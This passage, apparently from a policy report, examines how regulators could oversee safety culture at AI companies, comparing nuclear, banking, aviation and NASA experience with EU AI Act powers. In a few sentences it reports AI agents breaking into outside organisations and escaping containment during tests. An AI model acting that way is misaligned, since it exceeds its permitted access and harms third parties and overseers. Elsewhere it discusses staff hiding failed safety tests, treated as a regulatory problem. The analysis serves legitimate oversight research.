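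The staff also included some safeguards. Plants must still correct minor violations. Without taking enforcement action, inspectors can list noteworthy problems in a new section of their reports so that colleagues can check on them later. If headquarters approves, they can also record a finding that fails the new test when the problem is novel or keeps recurring without an effective fix. This exception would cover the clogged filters at Davis-Besse, but only if someone noticed the recurrence and thought it worth raising with headquarters.

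The NRC's Region III office, which oversees Midwestern plants including Davis-Besse, formally declined to concur with the proposal. The NRC has not published the office's objection, which concerned the new test. One NRC commissioner approved a reorganisation of the resident inspectors' work but warned that "the devil will be in the details".

The new test probably makes individual findings more reliable and the pattern harder to see. The practical loss may be small, because the old pattern rarely led to action. A larger loss is that the NRC can no longer rely on its best evidence for counting tags, which is the link between themes and later trouble. That evidence came from findings under the old rules, and it will take several years of new findings to learn whether the link still holds. The staff plan to finish their first review of the changes in December 2028. Before then, they could adjust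 the programme again with less publicity, because they now need only inform the Commission of changes that used to require its approval. According to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, some of those notices may not be public.

### Belgium's separate record of culture

Inspectors at Bel V, the technical subsidiary of Belgium's nuclear regulator, record observations about safety culture separately from violations, so a change in what counts as a violation need not affect what they can record. They note what they see and hear during ordinary visits and meetings. An inspector might write that a supervisor cut short a technician's question, or that a crew stopped work to check an odd reading. They describe the facts and the context, and link each note to a recognised attribute of safety culture. Bel V then analyses the notes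 together and discusses any pattern with the operator.

An observation isn't a finding of non-compliance, so the inspector doesn't have to prove that anyone broke a rule or that equipment was affected. An inspector could therefore record the supervisor's impatience at a plant where nothing has failed yet. The NRC's new list of noteworthy problems has a similar advantage, but its entries aren't tagged for culture, and the NRC mainly uses them to check that the plant fixed the problem.

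The Belgian method depends more on the individual inspector. One may see an abrupt supervisor where another sees an efficient one, and Schein warned about observers who project their own assumptions. The notes also give a regulator little leverage over an operator that disagrees with them. It would make sense for regulators to use both methods, with observations to suggest where to look and findings to support any action. For example, an inspector who notes three interrupted questions in the same department could then check how that department handled its last ten fault reports.

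### Findings an AI inspector could tag

An AI regulator could use the NRC's three areas almost unchanged. The table lists possible findings at an AI company and the records that would support them.

| Possible finding | Evidence | Most likely area |
|---|---|---|
| The company launched a model without an evaluation that its framework promised | The framework, test logs and release date | Human performance |
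| A failure came back after the company marked it as fixed | Tickets and later test results | Problem identification and resolution |
| The company reported a serious incident late | The date staff first knew and the date of the report | Depends on the reason for the delay |
| A manager overrode a tester's objection without the written reason that company policy requires | The objection and the launch approval | Safety-conscious work environment |

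The late report shows why a tag needs some investigation, since the same breach can reflect different cultural problems. The person responsible may have forgotten the deadline, which is a matter of human performance. The company may have taken three weeks to recognise the incident, which points to weak problem identification. Or an engineer may have recognised it on the first day and been afraid to say so.

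A manager may have good reasons to override an objection, so doing so is a failure only if the company broke a rule, such as a promise in its own framework to answer objections in writing. When two OpenAI employees warned about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack, executives reportedly told them that testing had to move fast. An inspector could have recorded that exchange immediately as a Belgian-style observation, but could have called it a finding only if the company had broken a rule.

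An actual-impact test would be especially unhelpful in AI. At the second AI company, testers rerun a failed toxic-gas test until the model passes, and nobody has yet made the gas. Under the NRC's 2026 approach, an inspector might record no finding because the company's other safeguards held. An AI regulator would do better to treat each failure the company left out of its records as a finding, whether or not harm followed.

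### Who would write the findings down

A nuclear site has at least two resident inspectors, who work there all year and can attend meetings, read fault reports and talk informally with staff. AI companies have no resident inspectors. The AI Office can request documents and receives reports of serious incidents, so from Brussels it could tag a late report or a skipped evaluation. It would rarely learn about an overridden objection unless somebody complained.

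Outside auditors could fill part of the gap if they had the access that Brundage and colleagues proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). An auditor who examined several companies could apply the same tags to all of them and see whether one company's testers were unusually reluctant to object. But the proposal's in-depth reviews of culture would be periodic, so auditors would mostly have to reconstruct past launches from records. A regulator would also need a right to see the tagged findings, because a company is unlikely to volunteer evidence of its own failings.

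The government evaluators whom the draft SAFE AI Act would place inside AI companies come closer to the nuclear model. Their main job would be to evaluate models, but by running tests beside the company's staff, they would also see how staff treat a bad result. The law would have to let them record what they saw. They would also need access to internal messages and test systems, because much of an AI company's work happens there, and they would see little of the argument before a launch just by sitting in the office. According to Transformer's account of the bills, most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

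Inspectors who work on site can still miss serious problems. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant had resident inspectors while acid was eating through the reactor's lid. Evaluators who spend years with one company may come to share its view of what is normal, so a government would be wise to rotate them and have someone off site read their notes.

### Too few companies to count

The NRC's thresholds make sense only where inspectors produce many findings at many similar sites. Plants crossed an area threshold 12 times in about ten years at roughly 55 sites, or about once every 46 years per site. If ten AI companies crossed a similar threshold at the same rate, a regulator would see a theme every four or five years and a cross-cutting issue about once every 27 years.

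Lowering the threshold creates a different problem, because small counts make it hard to tell a badly run company from an unlucky one. Suppose a well-run AI company averages 1.5 findings a year, a badly run one averages three, and the findings occur independently at random. The well-run company would reach a threshold of three through bad luck in about one year in five, and the badly run company would stay below it in about two years in five. Now suppose two nuclear plants also differ by a factor of two, but average 10 and 20 findings a year, and the threshold is 20. The better plant would reach it by chance only about once in 300 years.

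Waiting for three letters in a row would also take too long. The invented plant took two years to reach a cross-cutting issue. In that time, an AI company could release several generations of models, and the engineer's team might no longer exist.

The NRC's rule for fear among staff is a better model for AI because one well-documented case is enough to start asking questions. An AI regulator could treat a hidden test failure or a punished objection the same way, then look for a pattern in the company's existing records. For example, it could take the last 30 safety tests that failed within two weeks of a launch and check how many the company recorded, investigated and resolved before release. If the second company had properly handled only four of the 30, an inspector could see that something was wrong without waiting two years or comparing it with 55 other companies.

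## Imposing orders, penalties and conditions

An inspector who finds that a company mishandled 26 of its last 30 failed safety tests has good reason to think the company's safety culture is bad. To act on that, a regulator needs a legal breach and a remedy that will both survive an appeal. Culture requirements have rarely provided either, so regulators have used the same evidence in other ways.

### Why a bad culture is hard to charge

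A regulator has to give fair notice of what the law forbids before it punishes anyone. In 2012 the US Supreme Court threw out sanctions against the broadcasters Fox and ABC for brief swearing and nudity because the communications regulator had tightened its policy only after the programmes aired. The sanctions included about $1.24 million in fines on ABC and its stations. EU law has a similar principle of legal certainty. A company accused of an "unhealthy" culture would argue that it had no fair notice of what a healthy one was.

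The regulator also has to prove its case, mostly from patterns and impressions. The company can call satisfied employees as witnesses, and the staff who know most may not want to testify against their employer.

Whether causation matters depends on the duty. If a rule simply requires a sound culture, a company can break it without causing an accident. If the duty is to control a risk, the regulator has to show that the company's culture weakened its control of that risk. Suppose the second AI company releases the model that failed four times in a hundred, and somebody uses it to make a toxic gas. The company could argue that the person would have found the method elsewhere, or that a more careful company would also have accepted that failure rate.

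Choosing a remedy is the obstacle regulators most often overlook. After a file with the details of about 9,300 patients leaked from LabMD, a medical laboratory, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the company to run a reasonable data security programme. A federal appeals court struck down the order in 2018 because it didn't specify what the company had to do, so no court could have judged whether LabMD was complying. An order to have a healthy risk culture would be even vaguer, which helps explain why Norway's offshore regulator has never wanted to write one.

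### Punishing a single act

The simplest way around these problems is to punish something a particular person did. In 1993 the NRC fined Northeast Utilities $100,000 for harassing Paul Blanch, an engineering supervisor who had reported faults in safety instruments. The NRC based the fine on the ban on retaliation rather than on a rule about culture.

Three years later, the NRC's review group still found intolerance of dissent at the company's Millstone plant. One case can't show that fines never work, but this fine was tiny for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, and it didn't require anyone to treat the next engineer differently.

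A larger fine has the same limitation. In April 2005 the NRC proposed a $5.45 million fine, its largest at the time, over the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse. The owner had by then accepted that its managers had put production ahead of safety, but the NRC charged it with running the reactor with a leak and giving the agency inaccurate information, not with the poor safety culture that explained those violations.

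### Negotiating an order at Watts Bar

The NRC has come closest to ordering a change of culture by getting a company to agree to one. In November 2015 operators were restarting a reactor at Watts Bar, a Tennessee plant owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company. Managers outside the control room pressed them to continue despite the operators' doubts, and the water level in part of the cooling system then rose out of control. The following March the NRC warned TVA by letter that operators did not feel free to raise concerns, but the letter imposed no penalty.

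In July 2017, after mediation, TVA accepted a confirmatory order that covered all its nuclear plants. A company that accepts such an order gives up its right to a hearing, and the terms become legally binding. TVA had to train its managers, have outsiders assess its safety culture and have executives check proposed disciplinary action for signs of retaliation.

The apparent breach behind the order was also fairly concrete. TVA had agreed in 2009 to an earlier order about reviewing disciplinary action, and the NRC thought TVA had not followed it properly. In November 2020 the NRC proposed another $903,471 in penalties over the 2015 startup, for breaking procedures and giving the agency inaccurate information about it.

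Negotiation deals with two of the obstacles. TVA could not easily claim that it lacked notice of terms it had helped to write, and an inspector could check whether an assessment or a disciplinary review had taken place. But the regulator needs leverage, usually a breach it could otherwise punish. A signed agreement also does not guarantee that habits will change, since TVA needed a second order on much the same subject eight years after the first.

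### Limiting the business until it improves

A limit on growth costs a company more the longer the problem lasts, while a fine is a one-time cost. In February 2018, the US Federal Reserve barred the bank Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. Under pressure to meet sales targets, the bank's staff had opened accounts that customers had not asked for, possibly as many as 3.5 million.

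Many people would call this a culture problem, and the Federal Reserve came close to doing so in its order, where it blamed a strategy that put growth ahead of managing risk. But the order's legal basis was "unsafe or unsound" banking. That term is about as vague as "healthy risk culture", but decades of court rulings and examiners' manuals help define it. The bank consented to the order, so no court had to decide whether its conduct was unsafe or unsound.

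Wells Fargo had 60 days to submit plans for better board oversight and risk management. It then had to carry them out and pay for an independent review before the Federal Reserve would consider lifting the cap. The Federal Reserve lifted it in June 2025, after more than seven years. In the meantime, another regulator fined the bank $250 million in 2021 for slow progress on an earlier order, and a third reached a $3.7 billion settlement with it in 2022 over harm to customers. The cap evidently did not stop misconduct quickly, but it gave every chief executive a strong reason to keep working on controls that might otherwise have lost out to more profitable work.

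The Federal Aviation Administration used a similar restriction on Boeing. After a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in January 2024, the agency capped production of the aircraft that month at 38 a month. The cap stayed at 38 until October 2025, when the agency raised it to 42. The agency based the cap on its control over Boeing's licence to manufacture aircraft, not on a finding about culture, although the expert panel's criticisms of Boeing's safety culture came out a few weeks later.

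Boeing built far fewer than 38 a month for much of 2024, partly because of a strike, so the limit had little effect for long periods. The $3.1 million in fines that the agency proposed in September 2025 reveal more about culture. The agency alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee pressed a colleague who did certification work to approve an aircraft to meet a delivery date, after the colleague had decided that the aircraft did not comply. The colleague's position was close to that of the engineer two days before a launch. The agency could bring the charge because aviation law protects the independence of the people who certify aircraft.

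An AI regulator could apply the same principle by holding back a company's next release until the company had shown, over several months, that it recorded and resolved failed tests. The company would face more pressure than Wells Fargo did, because a rival's model can overtake its own within months. A wrong decision would therefore also do more damage, and the company would have more reason to challenge it in court.

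### Holding named managers liable

The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and later spread to most other financial firms, is meant to give executives a personal stake in following the rules. Every senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban that manager, but only if they prove that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament first passed a version that put the burden of proof on the manager, but dropped it before it took effect.

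The regime's best-known case concerned tone at the top. In 2016 Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a senior recruit. In May 2018 two regulators fined him £642,430 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence. They did not find that he had lacked integrity, and he kept his job. The regulators did not have to measure the culture at Barclays to penalise him, but the bank's staff could see how he had responded to a complaint and that he was fined for it.

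Few cases have followed. By September 2020 the Financial Conduct Authority had opened 34 investigations of senior managers, one of which had ended in a fine, according to figures that the consultancy Bovill obtained through a freedom of information request. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined a former technology chief at the bank TSB £81,620 for failing to properly supervise a supplier in a failed computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts.

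Supporters reply that managers behave better because they know their own names are on the document. In a survey that the Bank of England's regulatory arm published in 2020, about 95% of firms said the regime had improved individual behaviour. This is weak evidence, because firms had an obvious reason to give their own regulator a favourable answer, but personal liability probably has some effect.

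In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed changes intended to halve the regime's administrative burden, while keeping the principle that senior managers answer for their areas. But since September 2026 the conduct rules have also covered serious bullying and harassment at firms other than banks. Naming this behaviour in the rules lets regulators act on another part of workplace culture.

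The EU's AI Act has no equivalent. Under Measure 8.1 of the Code, a company decides which executive is responsible for a risk, but the Commission can fine only the company.

### Letting culture change the size of a penalty

A regulator has much less to prove if it considers culture only after establishing some other breach. US federal courts do this when they sentence companies. Since 2004 the Sentencing Guidelines have defined an effective compliance programme as one that, among other things, promotes "an organizational culture that encourages ethical conduct".

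The court starts with a base fine, which depends largely on the gain or loss from the crime. It then works out a culpability score, which starts at five points and determines the multiplier for the base fine. The table shows three companies, each with a base fine of $10 million.

| Company | Score | Fine range |
|---|---|---|
| No effective compliance programme | 5 | $10 million to $20 million |
| Effective programme | 5 − 3 = 2 | $4 million to $8 million |
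| At least 5,000 staff, and senior leaders took part in or condoned the crime | 5 + 5 = 10 | $20 million to $40 million |

For the same crime, the worst company's penalty range is five times the best company's. A company generally loses the credit for its programme if its senior leaders took part in the crime, so the Guidelines treat leaders' conduct as better evidence than their written statements.

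Courts almost never grant the credit. The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2022 that 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced since 1992 had received it. That figure probably understates the incentive, because prosecutors often settle with companies that have good programmes or decline to charge them, and those companies never reach sentencing. Prosecutors consider a company's culture when they make that choice, but they explain their decisions in much less detail than a judge would.

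This is probably the safest legal use of a culture requirement, because the company has already broken a law whose meaning is clear and the court has to decide only how blameworthy it was. The drawback is that someone must first commit a provable offence.

### What the AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has had four main powers over general-purpose models. One is to request documents and any other information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*. This is wide enough to cover staff surveys, bonus formulas and the history of a test limit, provided the Office can explain how they relate to compliance.

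The Commission can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, it may do so when the information it has gathered is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. Its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let it demand the same access to a model that the company's own employees have. That access would help it repeat the toxic-gas test but not find out why the engineer stayed silent, because none of these provisions mentions entering a company's offices or interviewing its staff. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (2026) notes that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside AI companies.

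The third power is to request measures. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may tell a company to take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU. The provision leaves a gap by omitting Article 55, the systemic risk article that Measure 8.3 is supposed to help a company meet. The Commission can require a company to mitigate a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It could therefore take a dangerous model off the market more easily than it could order the developer to reform its culture.

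Finally, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the company must have acted intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

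The same article allows fines for refusing information and for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The second ground may matter more for culture than the main offence, because it gives a company a reason to be careful when claiming that staff often use its reporting channels or that its testers speak up without fear.

### Whether the first requests asked about culture

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

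Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, described the topics to Euractiv that week (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the companies, and said some companies had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

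By October the requests had reached OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into outside organisations during tests that summer. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, which the AI Office found insufficient. The Office's advisory panel of independent scientists then contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to list every case of a model escaping containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessment and safety practices.

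None of these accounts mentions culture, leaders' conduct, incentives, staff surveys or the treatment of people who object. The Commission has not published the full requests, so they may include a question on culture that officials did not describe. It was sensible to start with security and containment after a summer of break-ins.

Two of the questions could still produce evidence of culture. A company's record of what it did with outside safety recommendations would show whether it listens to unwelcome advice. An honest list of changes after the break-ins would show whether it changed only the software or also how managers respond to warnings. Asking OpenAI about managers' responses would be a natural follow-up, since executives there reportedly dismissed a warning about monitoring months before the attack.

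### Does the Act reach what happens during testing?

The dispute over these incidents could decide how much of a company's culture the AI Office may examine. Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* reproduces the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Constantin reports that lawyers read this exclusion as putting testing outside the Act's scope. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the question as open.

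The Code supports a wider reading. Its signatories recognise that they should assess and mitigate risk throughout a model's life, including during development, before the model goes on sale. The Code also treats different versions of a model as one model for most purposes, so a test version of a model already on sale might not count as a separate research project. But a voluntary code can't widen the law it helps companies follow. Samwald and colleagues accept this in their glossary, which says that the Act's definitions prevail.

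If the lawyers are right, a company could let an unreleased model attack a stranger's servers and be liable only under other laws. The engineer's test is a less extreme case, taking place two days before a launch, so the model may still be exempt when it fails. But once the model is on sale, the company has to have evaluated it properly, and the failed result becomes evidence about a product that the Act clearly covers. The exemption gives the most complete protection to models that a company never releases, including powerful ones it uses only internally.

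### Two American routes

The FTC and California are pursuing AI companies under older laws not written for AI or safety culture. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, reported on 30 September that the FTC would examine OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The news came a day after technology leaders signed a pledge to regulate themselves. CBS News reported in October that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Axios reported that it had then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

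The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices. A company may have deceived customers if it tells them it never launches a model that has failed a safety test, and then launches one. The agency would have to show that the statement was misleading and mattered to customers, but not that the company's culture was unhealthy. A general claim to take safety seriously would be much harder to challenge, because nobody can say exactly when it became false.

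The FTC has also negotiated an order that holds a chief executive responsible for compliance. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy order and accepted a new one. The new order required the company to set up an independent privacy committee on its board. It also required its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to certify compliance every quarter, with penalties for false certification. A similar order could require an AI company's chief executive to certify how the company handles failed tests. After LabMD, the FTC would need to list the tasks that the certification covers.

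California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, which the state calls a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. It claims unfair business practices and public nuisance, which is conduct that unreasonably interferes with the rights of the public. Neither claim requires proof of a bad culture, but evidence that executives heard a warning and put speed first would make it harder for OpenAI to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

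The state's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend on how a court counted violations. The injunction could matter more, since a judge can order specific safeguards and punish a company that ignores them. In early December the suit was less than three weeks old, and OpenAI had not yet challenged the suit's claims in court.

### Building a case on Measure 8.3

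Suppose the second AI company has signed the Code and now sells its model in Europe. A tester uses the AI Office's whistleblower tool to report that colleagues reran the toxic-gas test six times the night before launch and kept only the passing result. The AI Office decides to bring a case about the company's risk culture.

| What the AI Office has to establish | The company's best reply |
|---|---|
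| The Act applies | The rerun tests were development work on a model not yet on sale |
| The company had a duty that it broke | Article 55 does not mention culture, and Measure 8.3 gives only examples |
| The culture was unhealthy | The policies are sound, and 85% of staff say they are comfortable raising concerns |
| The culture made the company's evaluation or mitigation of risk inadequate | One team made a mistake, and other safeguards kept the risk acceptable |
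| The company acted intentionally or negligently | Nobody told senior managers about the reruns |

The Office could probably show that the Act applies, because the company relied on the test when it put the model on sale. Its case would start to fail on the duty, because the Office can impose a fine only for a breach of the Act itself, and the company could argue that it managed systemic risk well enough without Measure 8.3.

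The company would also argue that it lacked notice of what Measure 8.3 required. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026), a report on how to interpret Commitment 8, offers priorities for implementing both Measure 8.1 and Measure 8.3. It gives a detailed checklist only for Measure 8.1, which it identifies as most in need of clarification. A company that ignored the priorities would now find it harder to claim that it did not know what was required, but one that followed them half-heartedly would still have ample room to dispute how much was required.

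A company's own published promises may give the AI Office little to quote against it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies and gave eight of them 10% or less on risk culture. xAI earned 50% for its commitment from the top with a statement that it "seriously considers safety and security", and a breach of that statement would be hard to prove.

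The procedural rules create a problem for staff who supply evidence on culture. Before the Commission can fine the company, it must send the company preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The company then receives every document that the findings mention, with confidential details removed, while its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the full file. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document if disclosure would do more harm than good. But in a testing team of four, a statement may still identify the tester who gave it, even with the name blacked out. The Office would do better to rely on the usage logs from the company's chips instead of the tester's statement.

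Even with strong logs, the case would most likely fail on causation. The raised limit, the chief executive's messages and the 26 mishandled tests would suggest a company-wide habit, but each is also evidence of a testing fault that the Office could charge without mentioning culture.

A regulator could bring two more direct charges without having to define a healthy culture. It could allege that the company evaluated its model inadequately, because it discarded five results and relied on the sixth. The Code requires signatories to keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including the results. If the company then told the AI Office that the model had passed without mentioning the earlier attempts, the regulator could also charge it with supplying misleading information, which is a separate offence.

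The hardest case to catch is a company openly making a bad judgement. Martino Lena argues that the AI Office cannot see how a company decides what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. The Office does have some visibility, because signatories have to keep track of key decisions such as raising a test limit, but it has to know which decision to ask about.

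Once the Office had proved a breach, culture could affect the fine. The Commission considers how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and must take account of commitments under the Code. It could treat a single hidden result as a lapse and 26 mishandled tests as more serious, much as American courts do with their culpability scores. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the fine could be anywhere up to €60 million, depending on that judgement.

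A settlement might achieve more than the fine. The Act lets the Commission bind a company to its commitments to mitigate a systemic risk, and the procedural rules allow it to reopen a closed case if the company breaks those commitments. The second company could agree that its software would store every test result, that an executive from outside the product team would approve any change to a limit, and that an outside monitor would report to the AI Office every three months. The Commission would have to tie each commitment to a systemic risk, which is easy for test records and harder for a staff survey. An inspector could then check each commitment, as the NRC could with the terms that TVA accepted for Watts Bar.

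## Checking whether the culture changed, and whether the lessons fit AI companies

A settlement can make a company store every test result, but it can't show whether testers have become more willing to report a bad one. To find that out, a regulator has to return later and compare testers' willingness with what it was before. Other industries have tried to change safety culture for decades, but there is less evidence about the results than the number of rules would suggest.

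### What the effect studies found

*How can we improve safety culture in transport organizations* (Nævestad, Hesjevoll and Phillips, 2018) found 20 evaluations of attempts to improve safety culture in transport: eight in road transport, five in aviation, four in rail and three at sea. Most reported improvements, but few had a comparison group, and the evaluations measured success in different ways. Companies whose programmes fail also have less reason to let researchers publish the results.

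The best rail evidence comes from Clear Signal for Action, a programme that US rail regulators sponsored at two Union Pacific sites and one Amtrak site. Workers observed each other using a checklist of safe and risky habits and gave feedback without any threat of discipline. Workers and managers then analysed the observations together and planned how to fix the causes of risky habits. In an evaluation that included control groups, survey scores improved, and risky behaviour and accidents fell sharply.

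Amtrak's own programme, Safe-2-Safer, also combined peer observation with coaching for managers, but it failed to improve safety. Some unions did not take part. Supervisors did not know their role, and the programme's design kept them off the steering committee. Amtrak had also stopped using injury rates as a target so that staff would report injuries more freely, but it did not replace them with another measure, and managers were no longer accountable for safety results. An AI company that sensibly declines to make its survey score a target could make the same mistake unless it keeps another measure, such as how long failed tests stay unresolved.

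Companies ran these programmes themselves, whereas a regulator has less direct influence. Nævestad, Hesjevoll and colleagues (2019), in *Strategies regulatory authorities can use to influence safety culture in organizations*, reviewed what regulators had tried in Norwegian petroleum, North American rail and nuclear power. They identified five strategies based on rules and six based on advice, but noted that little was known about what results to expect. The Norwegian interview study *Regulating the intangible*, for example, reports perceived effects and does not measure accidents.

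*How can regulatory authorities improve safety in organizations by influencing safety culture* (2021) helps explain why an effect is so hard to find. It describes six links between a culture rule and fewer accidents. They run from the rule to the regulator, from the regulator to the company, from managers to employees, between shared ways of thinking and acting, from culture to behaviour, and from behaviour to accidents. Any link can fail. If each held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only about 26% of the time (0.8 to the sixth power). Even if the AI Office did everything right, the effect could disappear somewhere between the second company's chief executive and the engineer's manager.

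Safety management systems have a longer but mixed record. The International Safety Management Code, compulsory in shipping since 1998, was meant to create a new safety culture at sea by making companies run such a system. According to Storkersen's dissertation, personal injuries in Norwegian coastal transport have since fallen, but ship accidents have risen. These trends don't prove the Code caused either change, and crews may have just reported fewer injuries. Still, a system might do more to prevent common small accidents than rare large ones. An AI company could similarly get better at fixing its models' rude answers without getting better at stopping a dangerous launch.

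The change is also slow. The University of Turku (2015) interviewed people in Finnish shipping in 2008 and 2009, a decade after the Code became compulsory, and found that the safety culture was still developing. One maritime inspector expected it to become established eventually, "but it will take time".

Companies may need a management system before they work on safety culture. *The limits of soft safety regulation* (2022) studied Sweden's transport regulator, which had made good safety culture a main part of its strategy. Companies in sectors where the law required a safety management system worked on reporting, just culture and continuous improvement. Road companies, which had no such duty, did not focus on safety culture. A controlled study in Israel found fewer safety violations in organisations that adopted an international standard for managing road safety, and its statistical analysis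 suggested that better safety culture explained the link. For AI, this is a reason to get the Code's measures on responsibilities and records working before expecting much from Measure 8.3.

### NASA after Columbia

NASA hoped to change its culture much faster. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 with seven people aboard, and investigators found that NASA's history and culture had contributed to the accident as much as any technical failure. The agency gave itself six months to show measurable progress and hired a consultancy, Behavioral Science Technology (BST), in February 2004.

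BST's *Assessment and Plan for Organizational Culture Change at NASA* (2004) reports a baseline from an anonymous survey that measured 11 aspects of the culture, including management credibility, teamwork and upward communication about safety. About 45% of NASA's employees answered, or 8,350 people according to Government Executive's *Earth to Managers* (2004). Contractors did not take part.

BST also compared the first tenth of the replies with the last tenth. This check is useful because people who answer only after several reminders may resemble those who never answer. The early group rated management credibility slightly lower, and BST found no other significant difference. Organisational support and upward communication scored lowest, as Dunn reported for CBS News. Some workers waited until a group interview was over to describe privately what stopped them from speaking up.

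From April 2004 the consultants coached senior executives at headquarters, then worked with managers at two NASA centres, Glenn and Stennis, and in two directorates of the Johnson Space Center. In September they repeated the survey in those three places. They reported in ISHN's *NASA's safety culture* (2005) that every score had risen and that managers' answers had improved more than other people's. BST's president said the process was working faster than it had at many organisations.

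There were good reasons to doubt these figures. BST had designed, run and evaluated the programme itself, under a contract that called for measurable improvement within six months. It repeated the survey only where it had been working, although much of NASA had not yet started the programme and could have served as a comparison. The managers whose scores rose most had also just spent months learning which answers counted as good.

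That December the astronaut John Young said he had asked about 100 people in the astronaut office whether NASA had changed its culture, and nobody had raised a hand. ISHN's *Perceptions clash on NASA's safety culture* (2004) contrasted his account with the administrator's claim of remarkable progress. A show of hands is weak evidence, since few people want to be the only one to raise a hand. But BST itself reported in February 2005 that a significant segment of staff at the targeted sites saw no change. According to *Work Remains for NASA's Culture Change* (2005), a space station programme employee told a NASA conference that year that better communication among managers had not necessarily reached the people below them.

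Mike Griffin became NASA's administrator in April 2005, and the agency soon decided to end the contract, 16 months into a three-year campaign. By then it had paid about $4.5 million of a possible $10 million, according to Government Executive's *NASA cancels $10 million culture change contract* (2005). NASA said it would continue the work itself. BST's chairman warned in ISHN's *NASA pulls plug on culture change contract* that some staff would think managers disagreed with the lessons. He had an interest in keeping the contract, but a programme that depends on leaders' support is vulnerable when the leader changes.

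NASA surveyed its culture again in 2007. Its senior managers concluded that "more can be expected" on open communication and organisational support, according to NASA Watch's *NASA Culture Survey*. Much the same subjects had scored lowest in 2004, although the scores may have risen in between.

The clearest improvement came from practice. The mission management team, which handles problems during a flight, spent two and a half years on training and simulations before the next launch. NASA (2013) describes the team as "far superior" to what the agency had for more than 19 years. This is again NASA's judgement of itself, but rehearsing difficult decisions addresses the problem more directly than asking people how they feel. An AI company could rehearse what it would do if a model failed a test two days before launch.

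### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Even an independent evaluator would have had trouble interpreting NASA's scores, because a programme that follows a disaster starts at an unusual moment.

Part of the problem is luck. Suppose 20 identical plants each average five incidents a year, with random ups and downs. In a given year, the unluckiest plant will typically have about nine. If its owner responds with a culture programme, the expected number of incidents the next year is about five, a fall of 44%, even if the programme does nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. One of the aviation studies in the 2018 review evaluated a US Navy programme that began after a spike in dangerous incidents, which is when this effect is most likely to mislead.

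Regression to the mean probably doesn't explain all of NASA's improvement. Glenn and Stennis had started below the agency's average, so some recovery was likely anyway. But scores also rose in the two directorates at Johnson, a centre that had started above the average.

A disaster also changes people's behaviour without any programme to change the culture, because they have just lost colleagues, their managers are frightened and outsiders are watching. Both of NASA's 2004 surveys took place while the shuttle was grounded, when nobody had to object to a shuttle launch. And since the "before" survey came a year after the accident, it couldn't show what the culture had been like during Columbia's last flight.

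The accident record can't settle whether NASA's culture changed either. Young put the shuttle's failure rate at one in 57 flights. After the Columbia accident, the shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing a crew before it retired in 2011. If the risk had stayed at one in 57, the chance of 22 safe flights would still have been about 68%.

A regulator can get a fairer comparison by having a company introduce a change in half of its testing teams first and in the rest six months later. Both halves would experience the same scare and launches. The regulator should measure again two or three years later, preferably after a launch under real commercial pressure.

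### Better documents, same decisions

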